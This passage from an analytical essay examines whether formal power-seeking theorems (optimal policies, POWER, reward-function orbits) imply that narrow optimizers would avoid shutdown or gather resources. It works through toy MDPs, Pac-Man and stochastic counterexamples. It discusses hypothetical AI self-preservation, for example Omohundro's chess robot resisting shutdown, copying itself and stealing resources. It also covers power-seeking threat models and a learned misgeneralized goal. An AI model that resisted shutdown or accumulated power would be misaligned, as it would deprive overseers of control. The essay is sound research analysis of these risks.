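# What Formal Power-Seeking Theorems Imply for Narrow Optimizers in Rich Environments

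## What is claimed about narrow optimizers, and the terms needed to test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals. For example, a program built to prove theorems and a program built to sell shoes will each usually achieve more if they keep running and have more computing power. The thesis matters in discussions of AI risk because a capable system that gathered power for such reasons could come into conflict with people even if nobody had given it a hostile goal. Since 2019 several researchers have put the thesis into mathematical form. Their power-seeking theorems show, roughly, that in many formal worlds the best course for an idealised agent, under most possible goals, is to stay active, keep options open or gather resources.

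The conditions of these theorems refer to the environment and to the set of possible goals. No term in them stands for the agent's general intelligence. Some readers have therefore drawn a conclusion about narrow optimizers, meaning systems that select actions well by one measure or in one domain and lack broad competence outside it. A chess engine is one example, and a program that plans delivery routes is another. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

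Premise 1: In environments with a certain structure, the optimal course of action for most goals avoids shutdown and keeps options open.

Premise 2: Whether an environment has that structure does not depend on how intelligent the agent in it is.

Premise 3: A system can choose well within one environment without being generally intelligent.

Conclusion: A narrow optimizer in such an environment has, for most goals it might have, an incentive to seek power.

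It is easy to take one more step, often without noticing it, and conclude that the narrow optimizer would in fact seek power.

The argument draws most heavily on Alex Turner's 2021 post *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, which informally explains the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. Turner wrote that the structure of the agent's environment often causes instrumental convergence, and that the environment can offer many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be. In a notice since added to the post, Turner stands by the technical explanations but, as of 2024, no longer endorses the post as a whole because its speculation seems wrong.

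### The older thesis and its condition

Before the theorems, writers stated instrumental convergence as a claim about intelligent agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed. Omohundro's favourite illustration was a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that such a robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. This robot has a narrow goal, but it would need broad abilities to do all this. The talk restricts the prediction to systems that have become "sufficiently powerful", and its reasoning assumes that they have some ability to model the future effects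 of their actions, whereas ordinary chess engines model only the future of a chessboard.

The condition is more explicit in the version that most later authors quote. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, held that several instrumental values would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so the paper concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. Bostrom also noted that agents without efficient technology for acquiring resources may often find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A lack of ability can therefore hide an incentive from an agent or remove it.

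Neither author, then, offers much direct support for a claim about narrow systems. The theorems seem to offer more because they apparently don't require the agent to be intelligent. They may still assume it, however, since Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". They left extending the theory to the policies that real systems learn for future work.

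### A small model

The theorems use a standard model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to any given next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

For example, a floor-polishing machine might work in a building with five states. It starts in the hall, where it can either roll onto a plate that permanently cuts its power or enter a corridor. From the corridor it can go into the kitchen or the workshop, and the door of either room locks behind it. The state with the power cut is a shutdown state, meaning one that the agent can never leave. The agent can never leave the kitchen or the workshop either, so only the modeller's label distinguishes the shutdown state from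 those two.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and stands for the agent's goal. Suppose the kitchen gets 1, shutdown gets 0.6 and everything else gets 0. It may look odd that shutdown has a positive score, but nothing in the model makes shutdown bad, and a goal can rank it above everything else. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies we need to know how much later rewards count, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, settles this. The reward at step t counts for γ^t of its face value, so the total is

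R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If the machine rolls onto the plate, it collects 0.6 at every step from the first on, for a discounted total of 0.6γ/(1−γ). If it heads for the kitchen, it collects nothing in the corridor and then 1 at every step from the second on, for a total of γ²/(1−γ). When γ is 0.5, the plate is worth 0.6 and the kitchen 0.5, so the optimal policy shuts the machine down. When γ is 0.9, the plate is worth 5.4 and the kitchen 8.1, so the optimal policy keeps it running. The two options are worth the same when γ is 0.6.

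With γ still at 0.9, there are six ways to assign the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 to shutdown, the kitchen and the workshop. The corridor is the better choice in four of them. More goals favour the corridor because two of the three places where the machine can end up lie beyond it, and this is the basic idea behind the theorems.

The complete optimal policy for this machine has two entries that matter, one for the hall and one for the corridor. Premise 3 is therefore true, at least of small environments, where being optimal in an MDP does not require general intelligence or anything else we would ordinarily call intelligence. In a large environment, no existing system, narrow or otherwise, could compute the optimal policy. An argument that uses the word "optimal" can therefore shift between very different levels of competence without any change in its wording.

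### Actions belong to the environment

Turner and colleagues use the term "rewardless MDP" for the states, actions and transitions of an MDP without its reward function. In the theorems, this triple is the environment, and the agent is a policy defined on it. The actions available to the agent are therefore part of the environment, although in everyday speech we would call them a fact about the agent.

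This is ordinary practice in the field. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors.

Suppose the owner of the building installs a lift off the corridor and fits the polishing machine with a device that calls the lift. The machine can now reach ten more floors, each with a room where it could end its journey. Its program hasn't changed, and in the model it is the same agent in a richer environment, meaning one where the available actions can lead to many different lasting outcomes. If the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the thirteen final states, a sufficiently far-sighted machine should choose shutdown in one case out of thirteen, down from one in three. Giving a system a web browser or a company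 credit card enriches its environment in the same way.

Writers on AI policy make a similar distinction using different terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "affordances" to mean the environmental resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. It distinguishes these from capabilities (what the system can do under ideal conditions) and permissions (what it has authority to do).

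This distinction is not always easy to maintain, because the modeller decides how coarse an action is. If the actions are single keystrokes, then every system with a keyboard has the same actions, and skill is the ability to find the sequence that breaks into a server. If "break into the server" is itself on the list of actions, the modeller has already assumed that skill, and the environment alone will appear to produce the incentive. Anyone who applies a theorem to a narrow system has to check which of these descriptions the model uses.

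### Four things that "narrow" can mean

A narrow goal concerns few features of the world, such as winning at chess or calculating digits of pi. A system with a narrow goal can have any level of ability, but the classic cautionary examples assume very great ability. In Bostrom's smallest case, an agent's goal is to make 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to check the count, and to check the check, for as long as no other action offered a higher expected score. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise discusses a goal as narrow as solving one mathematical conjecture, but assumes throughout that a superhumanly intelligent system is pursuing it. These examples show that a modest goal does not guarantee modest means, but they do not show what a weak system would do.

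Narrow competence is skill in one domain without skill in others, and this is the meaning closest to the claim under test. Turner sketches a future in which such systems cause a loss of control. In it, thousands of "narrowly scoped" programs, descended from today's advertising software, compete for human attention and resources until nobody can remove them. Commercial competition between the firms that run the programs drives this outcome. No single program has to plan to gain power, so the scenario could happen even if the theorems did not apply to narrow systems.

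Training can also be narrow, meaning that a system has encountered only a few kinds of situations. It is then usually unclear which goal the system has learned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data, which would make narrow training a source of risk rather than a protection against it.

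Finally, a system may have a small set of actions. This limit is part of the environment, for the reason given above, and an operator can quickly remove it by allowing more actions. A program whose only outputs are legal chess moves has no action that affects its power supply. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes the related objection to Omohundro that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches. That seems right about existing chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a system whose goal refers to the outside world and which has few actions only for now.

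These properties are largely independent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats limits on intelligence and limits on actions as separate safeguards. Developers can keep a system's intelligence narrow by training it on a limited dataset or by distilling it from a more general model, and they can also confine its actions to a domain such as driving. Distillation produces narrow competence from a system whose training was broad.

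### Incentive and behaviour

An agent has an incentive to take an action when the action would serve its goal. Its behaviour is what it actually does, and many things can keep it from acting on an incentive. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, describes only an incentive: if your goal is good chess, and you play no chess once someone turns you off, then "you should try" to prevent it. The earlier talk turns the same idea into a prediction about behaviour, that the robot "will resist being turned off".

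Thorstad finds the same gap in Bostrom's definition and splits it into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. The first does not imply the second, because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of being caught. The degree of power-seeking also matters. A polishing machine that steers around its power plate is avoiding shutdown, but that falls far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which the arguments about catastrophe require.

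A narrow optimizer may fail to act on an incentive simply because its program doesn't cover the necessary action, even without a conflict of values. For example, a machine has an incentive to use a lift as soon as its owner installs one, but it won't use the lift if its program has no entry for the call button.

The reverse is also possible, and it is probably the strongest argument for the claim about narrow systems. A machine can avoid its power plate without representing power, plates or the future, simply because training discarded every version of its program that rolled onto the plate. The optimisation happened during training, so the finished system needs no insight into its own incentives. Turner describes something like this for more capable agents, which might learn to prioritise staying alive and gaining resources because doing so had raised their scores in training.

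Writers on the subject disagree about how much the environment alone can tell us about behaviour. Zack M. Davis has called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Turner replied in a later post, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, with the example of a person in a hallway that has a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. The layout prevents the person from having both fruits, but to predict which door they will take, we must know something about how they choose. A commenter on the post answered that counting possibilities can still be the right first explanation. For example, someone who slides a door shut between two containers of gas will practically never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that lopsided, even though a device that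 tracked each particle could in principle do so. The commenter left open whether AI systems resemble the person at the sliding door or the device. That is largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a route planner and a general-purpose agent.

### What the evidence has to settle

The claim about narrow optimizers combines contributions from three sources, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

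The polishing machine's incentive came from its environment, where two of its three final states lay beyond the corridor. We need to know which real settings have a similar structure, and whether the answer depends on how we describe the states and actions.

"Most goals" means most of a set that the theorist defines, and designers do not pick goals from that set at random. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of attaining near-absolute power, which few narrow systems have.

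Competence matters because a system, or the process that trained it, must find the actions that the incentive favours. In a building with five states, this takes almost no competence. Whether a narrow optimizer could act on the incentive at all depends on how quickly the required competence grows as the environment becomes richer.

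## Theorems about optimal policies

Counting options was easy for the polishing machine because it had only three possible end states and could leave none of them. In most environments, an agent can also move in cycles, collect rewards along the way, or reach a state by chance. Turner and colleagues extended the counting to these cases and proved that if one part of an environment offers everything another part does and more, the larger part is the better choice under most reward functions. What this result implies depends on how they define "option", "power" and "most".

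Their running example has eight states, which are easier to follow with plain names:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Shutdown, left gate or right gate |
| Shutdown | Nowhere else |
| Left gate | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | Stay, or go to L2 |
| L2 | L1 only |
| Right gate | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | Stay, or go to R2 |
| R2 | Stay, or go to R1 |

The two sides differ only in that the agent can stay in R2 indefinitely, whereas from L2 it must go straight back to L1.

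### Options and POWER

To compare two states we need a list of what the agent can do from each. A list of policies would be too long, since many policies differ only in what they prescribe for states the agent never reaches. Turner and colleagues list visit distributions instead. The visit distribution of a policy gives, for each state x, the expected discounted time that the agent spends there:

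f(x) = P(s₀ = x) + γP(s₁ = x) + γ²P(s₂ = x) + …

Suppose the agent starts in L1 and γ is 0.5. If it stays, f is 2 at L1 and 0 everywhere else. If it alternates between L1 and L2, f is 4/3 at L1 and 2/3 at L2. The entries always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 here, so a policy only determines how that total is divided among the states. A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by its state's reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore earn the same under every reward function, so it makes sense to count them as one option.

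On this count, the agent has one option at shutdown, two at L1 (stay or alternate) and three at R1 (stay, alternate, or move to R2 and stay there). Alternating between R1 and R2 earns a weighted average of the two rooms' rewards, so the agent can always do at least as well by settling in the better room. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can leave them out of their results. Alternating between L1 and L2 is not dominated, because the agent cannot settle in L2. If L2 has a high reward, going back and forth is the best way to collect it.

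POWER measures how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over many goals. It follows a prominent philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the largest discounted total that an agent with reward function R can get from state s, and let R vary according to some probability distribution D. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns the rest, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a weighted average of the rewards at future steps.

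Now let D give every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. At shutdown the agent receives the same reward for ever, and on average that reward is 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. At R1 the agent can take the better of two rewards, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. L1 takes slightly more work. Let a be the reward at L1 and b the reward at L2. Staying is worth a. Alternating brings b, then a, then b again, and is worth (b + γa)/(1+γ). The agent should stay if a is larger and alternate if b is larger, so its best option is worth (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ). Since max(a, b) averages 2/3 and a averages 1/2,

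POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

When γ is 0.5, this is about 0.61, which puts L1 between shutdown and R1. As γ approaches 0, it rises to 2/3, the same as R1, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to leave L2 afterwards. As γ approaches 1, it falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, because in the long run the agent can spend at most half its time in L2.

The definition of power uses rewards, whereas an older measure, called empowerment, roughly counts the states within reach. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and that in some environments empowerment keeps changing with whether n is odd or even. They also give two environments with equal empowerment, one of which clearly allows more control over the agent's whole path.

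In the paper's sense, one action seeks power compared with another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER, even if both actions lower the agent's POWER. At γ = 1, POWER is about 0.81 at the start, 0.67 at the right gate, 0.58 at the left gate and 0.5 at shutdown. Every move from the start lowers POWER, and going right counts as power-seeking because it lowers POWER the least. The agent in this example gives up its options more slowly than it could, rather than accumulating control as the paper's title may suggest.

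The definitions alone also don't guarantee that optimal policies seek POWER. An appendix to the paper describes an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3. With uniform rewards, the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most goals. Any general link between POWER and optimal behaviour therefore needs conditions and a proof.

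### What "most" means

All of these figures depend on the uniform distribution. If D always put the only reward on shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER. To show that R1 gives the agent more power than shutdown without relying on one chosen distribution, Turner and colleagues reshuffled the rewards among the states.

Take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions is its orbit. If the eight rewards all differ, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has reward 1 and the other seven have 0, it has eight members. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function, "f₁ ≥ f₂ for most reward functions" means that in every orbit

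(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

Below, ≥most denotes this relation. The paper defines it for distributions over reward functions, which can be reshuffled in the same way. A single reward function is a special case of such a distribution.

The eight-member orbit shows how the count works. Suppose a far-sighted agent, here one that maximises its long-run average reward, has to decide whether to shut down. If the 1 is on shutdown, the agent should shut down. If the 1 is on L1, R1 or R2, it should go there and stay. If the 1 is on L2, it should alternate, for an average of 1/2. If the 1 is on the start or one of the gates, its average is 0 whatever it does, because it passes through those states at most once. Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote, which here is four to one against shutdown with three abstentions.

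This notion of "most" is demanding because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, however unusual the reward values. It is also lenient, because half of each orbit is enough once we set ties aside, and every member counts equally, including reward functions that no designer would write down. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

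If a distribution treats all states alike, as the uniform distribution does, reshuffling the states leaves it unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit. An inequality that holds for most distributions in its orbit must therefore hold for the uniform distribution itself. This is why the POWER values worked out above have to agree with the theorems.

R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions, and L1 has at least as much as shutdown for most distributions. This does not imply that the whole ranking holds for most distributions, because the two majorities may consist of different members of an orbit.

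### More options, more POWER

The paper's Proposition 6.6 compares two states. It relies on the idea that one set of options can contain a copy of another. This is the case if we can swap some pairs of states and thereby turn every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. For example, swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. "Stay in L1" becomes "stay in R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" becomes "alternate between R1 and R2". Both are available at R1, which has one further option, to move to R2 and stay. Writing F(s) for the set of options at s, the proposition is:

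If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options in F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement fails for every γ in (0, 1), so the advantage is strict.

Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to actions. Let F(s | a) be the options at s that begin with action a, and suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Then, for every γ:

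- If the agent can never return to s after taking a′, action a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then P(a is optimal at s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal at s).

At the start of the eight-state environment, going right meets both conditions compared with going left, so it tends to seek POWER and to be optimal, however patient the agent is.

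Turner and colleagues also apply the proposition to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether keeping options open is alarming or considerate, because that depends on which options they are and who else has an interest in them.

### Why reshuffling works

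The proof turns a reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one that favours the larger set. Let γ be 0.5, and let the rewards be 0.9 at L1, 0.3 at L2, 0.4 at R1 and 0.6 at R2. This reward function favours L1, because an agent in L1 can stay there for 0.9 a step, while an agent in R1 can do no better than move to R2 for 0.6.

If we swap the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, R1 becomes more valuable than L1. An agent in R1 can stay there for 0.9. An agent in L1 does best by alternating between L2, where the reward is now 0.6, and L1, where it is 0.4. This is worth (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.5, or about 0.53.

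The same thing happens with any reward function R that favours L1. Call the reshuffled version R*. Then

best from R1 under R* ≥ best from L1 under R > best from R1 under R ≥ best from L1 under R*

which in the example is 0.9 ≥ 0.9 > 0.6 ≥ 0.53. The inequality on the left holds because an agent in R1 can copy, after the swap, anything that it could have done in L1 before it. The middle one is the assumption that R favours L1. The one on the right is the copying argument again: whatever the agent can do in L1 after the swap, it could have done in R1 before.

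The swap therefore turns every reward function that favours L1 into one in the same orbit that favours R1. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because making the swap a second time restores the original. So in any orbit, at least as many reward functions favour R1 as favour L1.

Some reward functions favour R1 both before and after the swap. For example, rewards of 0.2 at L1, 0.7 at L2, 0.5 at R1 and 0.65 at R2 favour R1 by 0.65 to 0.53. After the swap they still favour R1, by 0.7 to 0.6, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. Because of reward functions like this one, R1 has a clear majority rather than a possible tie.

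The full proofs are longer mainly because they allow for chance and for other options elsewhere in the environment. Proving that an action is optimal, rather than just better than one alternative, requires that the swap leave the agent's other options unchanged. The side condition in the second part of Proposition 6.9 ensures this.

### Far-sighted agents and shutdown

Proposition 6.9 does not determine whether the agent should go right or shut down. The agent collects the shutdown reward from the first step on if it shuts down, but if it goes right, it must spend that step at the gate, where it cannot stay. So no option on the right is an exact copy of shutting down. The delay can matter, as it did for the polishing machine when γ was 0.5.

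Turner and colleagues concede that exact copies are hard to find. They get a more widely applicable result by setting γ to 1, so that only the long-run average reward counts and the journey costs nothing. An option then reduces to its recurrent state distribution, the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run:

d(x) = limit of (1−γ)f(x) as γ approaches 1

From the start there are six of these. The agent can spend all its time in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or it can divide its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. The last is dominated, as before. Proposition 6.12 says that states from which the agent can reach more of these distributions, in the same sense of containing a copy, have more POWER at γ = 1 for most distributions over rewards. Theorem 6.13 makes the corresponding claim about behaviour:

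Let D and D′ be sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and the remaining non-dominated distributions share no states with D or D′, then P(some member of D is optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is optimal).

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state. Suppose the agent can reach a state x and stay there, and can also reach another state y and stay there. Then

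P(ending anywhere other than x is optimal) ≥most P(ending in x is optimal)

and if there is a third such state, the reverse fails. To prove it, swap x with y. The theorem's condition about the remaining distributions holds automatically, because none remain.

The corollary applies to R2 as well as to shutdown. For most reward functions, a far-sighted agent has an alternative at least as good as staying in R2 forever. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Optimal robots tend not to idle on that spot permanently, but they may well roll across it. Shutdown differs only in that the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that would do better elsewhere has to avoid it completely.

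### How often shutdown is optimal

In the eight-state environment we can calculate the exact probability. Let the rewards be uniform again, and let x be the reward at shutdown. A far-sighted agent should shut down if x is higher than the rewards at R1, R2 and L1 and also higher than the average of L1 and L2. The rewards at R1 and R2 both fall below x with probability x². The two conditions on L1 and L2 mark out a region of the unit square whose area G(x) is

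G(x) = 3x²/2 when x is at most 1/2

G(x) = 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 when x is above 1/2

The probability that shutdown is optimal is the integral of x²G(x) from 0 to 1, which is 3/320 + 217/960 = 113/480, or about 23.5%. A similar integral gives 226/480 (47.1%) for going right, which leaves 141/480 (29.4%) for going left. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the three states it can reach in one step, and each action is optimal with probability 1/3. Far-sightedness therefore lowers the probability that shutdown is optimal by about ten percentage points and raises the probability that going right is optimal by nearly fourteen.

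Corollary 6.14 guarantees much less than this. It allows half of the reward functions in each orbit to favour shutdown, and Turner and colleagues left open whether an environment with more symmetries would produce a stronger tendency. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that it would in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their Corollary D.12 states that if the agent can reach n other states and stay in them, then in every orbit the reward functions that favour ending elsewhere outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to one. Their proof uses n swaps instead of one. It matches each reward function that favours shutdown with n others, each made by swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the n states, and counts none of them twice.

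Here n is 3, for L1, R1 and R2, so shutdown can be optimal for at most a quarter of any orbit, ties aside. Uniform rewards make all members of an orbit equally likely, so the 25% limit also applies to the probability that shutdown is optimal, which is 23.5%. If the agent could only stay put, the four places where it can do so would be equally likely to be best, and the probability would be exactly 25%. The actual probability is lower by 7/480, about 1.5 percentage points, because alternating between L1 and L2, which the bound ignores, is sometimes better than shutdown even when shutdown is better than staying in any of the other three places.

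For a single state like shutdown the general limit is 1/(n+1), which matches the one-in-thirteen chance for the polishing machine with a lift.

### Pac-Man

In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Turner and colleagues keep the rules for how one screen leads to the next but discard the score. Each screen is a state, and a reward function can assign any number to any screen. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final screen.

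In the paper's example, a ghost is close by on the left. If the player goes left, the game ends. Other directions let the player reach thousands of other recurrent state distributions, many of which consist of staying in a single state, so by Corollary 6.14 far-sighted optimal policies tend not to go left. One can draw this conclusion without computing an optimal policy or knowing exactly how many screens there are.

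Turner and Tadepalli illustrate how the tendency grows with the number of outcomes. With only three outcomes (death, a cherry and an apple), four of the six ways to assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0 favour staying alive, just as four of six favoured the polishing machine's corridor. They suggest that in the full game, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once. Their bound would give that figure if the player could reach 999,999 other states and stay in them.

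Hardly any of the goals in this count resemble the game's score, and most assign unrelated numbers to screens that differ by one pellet. Turner and Tadepalli remark that typical reward functions would look like random noise to a human. An optimal player that escapes the ghost may still be heading for a particular "game over" screen that happens to have the highest reward. Each death leaves its own final screen, so many of the alternatives to dying now are later deaths with different pellets left in the maze.

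### What the proofs use

These results require the environment's transitions to have a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that any state can have any reward.

The remaining assumption is optimality, which the proof uses whenever it compares the best the agent can do in one place with the best it can do in another. In the chain of inequalities above, the agent in R1 earns 0.9 only if it uses the option that the swap has made valuable. If it overlooks that option, the first inequality can fail. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to suboptimal agents, but these theorems do not cover them.

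If an agent's behaviour is optimal, the theorems apply in the same way however it arrives at its policy. It might search through possible futures, consult a table that someone else filled in, or follow habits left over from training. To this extent, the claim about narrow optimizers is right.

However, a short table is enough for optimal behaviour only in environments about as small as the polishing machine's building. In Pac-Man, an optimal player for a typical reward function would have to steer itself and the ghosts into one exact arrangement out of an enormous number, which is much harder than playing for points. A program that excels at the ordinary game is a narrow optimizer in the everyday sense, but it is nowhere near optimal for most of the goals the theorem covers.

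### What a theorem of this kind can show

Turner and colleagues cite sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who had suggested that worries about power-seeking machines might come from projecting human instincts onto them. The theorems answer this objection for optimal agents, because they derive the tendency to seek power from the structure of the environment without assuming any instincts. Someone who doubts that a given system has an incentive to avoid shutdown can now specify whether the doubt concerns the transitions, the symmetry, the set of goals or the assumption of optimality.

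The theorems show that, for each reward function, at least half of its orbit, counting ties, favours the larger set of options. They cannot establish whether a particular reward function does, and the one the designer wrote may belong to the other half. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count does not take into account. They add that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that do not reward bad forms of power-seeking. That is plausible, but they do not prove it.

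Theorem 6.13 also covers only perfectly far-sighted agents, which maximise average reward, and not agents with γ slightly below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding link for the probability of being optimal to future work.

Applying the model to human affairs requires still more assumptions. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and they conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But the eight-state environment contains no people, and the corollary shows only that an agent tends to pick a different ending when its own actions can lead to one. If an operator can cut the power whatever the agent does, the agent can neither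 choose nor avoid shutdown, and the corollary gives no reason to expect it to act differently. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

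## How the results depend on the environment and on its description

The theorems rely on exact copies, which small changes to an environment can destroy. After such a change, the conclusion may or may not still hold, so each condition needs to be checked separately. The results also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states, because this affects the number of options.

### Exact copies

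Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every discount rate, so the copy must match the original step by step. Adding one short passage behind the right gate of the eight-state environment breaks the match with the left side, because the agent then reaches R1 and R2 a step later, yet few people would say the right side has lost its advantage.

Theorem 6.13 has much looser requirements because it concerns only the long run. The length of the passage makes no difference, and any two places where the agent can stay count as exact copies of each other.

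Turner and colleagues argue that many reinforcement learning environments meet this theorem's condition because they are spatially regular. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run options fall into three matching sets, one for each room. Such regularity is common in simulated worlds because programmers build them from repeated parts. Real buildings are less regular, which matters when the robot's options include patrols as well as places to stop.

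The theorems can apply to environments with cycles such as patrols, and the eight-state environment has two. But cycles can also prevent the match between options that Theorem 6.13 requires. Suppose the left door leads to a one-way loop of three rooms where the machine can never stop, and the right door leads to 1,000 rooms, each of which locks once the machine enters. Theorem 6.13 does not apply, because no option on the right is a copy of circling the loop. The right door is still the better choice for nearly all goals. Circling earns the average of three rewards, which can beat the best of the other 1,000 only if the highest of all 1,003 rewards lies in the loop, and this happens in at most 3 of every 1,003 reshufflings. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that violates them may have the same tendency for another reason.

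### Chance

Turner and colleagues write that their theorems apply to stochastic environments, where an action can lead to different states by chance, but they concede that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet. A stronger objection is that the theorems almost never apply once chance is involved. The definitions allow any transition probabilities, but a copy must reproduce them exactly. If one action causes shutdown with probability 0.7516 and that figure appears nowhere else in the environment, reshuffling the states will usually not produce a match.

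How much this matters depends on what chance affects. Suppose the polishing machine's wheels slip one time in ten, so it stays where it is and has to try again. If the machine maximises its long-run average reward, the delays do not lower that average, because the machine is certain to arrive eventually, so Corollary 6.14 still applies.

Now suppose the corridor floor is uneven, and one time in ten the machine rolls into the wrong room. Beyond the corridor, it can choose either a 90% chance of the kitchen and a 10% chance of the workshop, or the reverse. Neither option is a copy of shutdown, which is certain, so the corollary does not apply.

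This time the conclusion fails too. Take a reward function that gives 1 to every state except one, which gets 0. Its orbit has five members:

- If the 0 is on shutdown, the machine should take the corridor.
- If the 0 is on the kitchen, shutdown guarantees 1 a step, while heading for the workshop is worth only 0.9 on average. The machine should shut down.
- If the 0 is on the workshop, it should shut down for the same reason.
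- If the 0 is on the hall or the corridor, the options tie, because the machine passes through those states only once.

Shutdown is therefore the better choice for twice as many goals as staying on. These goals require the machine to avoid one room, and it can be sure of doing so only by switching off.

The average tendency is more robust. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the machine enters the wrong room with probability ε (up to one half), shutdown is optimal with probability (1+ε)/3. That is 33.3% on an even floor, where ε is 0, and 36.7% when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.5, there are still two rooms beyond the corridor, but the machine has no influence over which one it enters, and shutdown is optimal half the time.

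Turner and colleagues hope that future work will deal with sets of options that are "almost similar". This example suggests that such work could show that small irregularities need not change the odds much when goals come from a smooth distribution. However, a claim about at least half of every orbit can fail as soon as irregularities appear.

The same problem affects the Pac-Man example. If even one ghost moved at random throughout the game, the player might be unable to guarantee any particular final screen. Corollary 6.14 would then not establish that staying alive, rather than dying immediately, is optimal for most goals, although that might well still be true.

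### Actions that the agent can undo

If an agent can return to the start after going left, it can still reach everything on the right. Both side conditions in Proposition 6.9 then fail. Theorem 6.13 may still show where a far-sighted agent tends to end up, but it doesn't show which way the agent goes first.

Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 5.5 how little POWER is at stake in such moves. Suppose all rewards lie between b and c, and the agent can move from s to s′ in one step, and back again in one step, with certainty. Then

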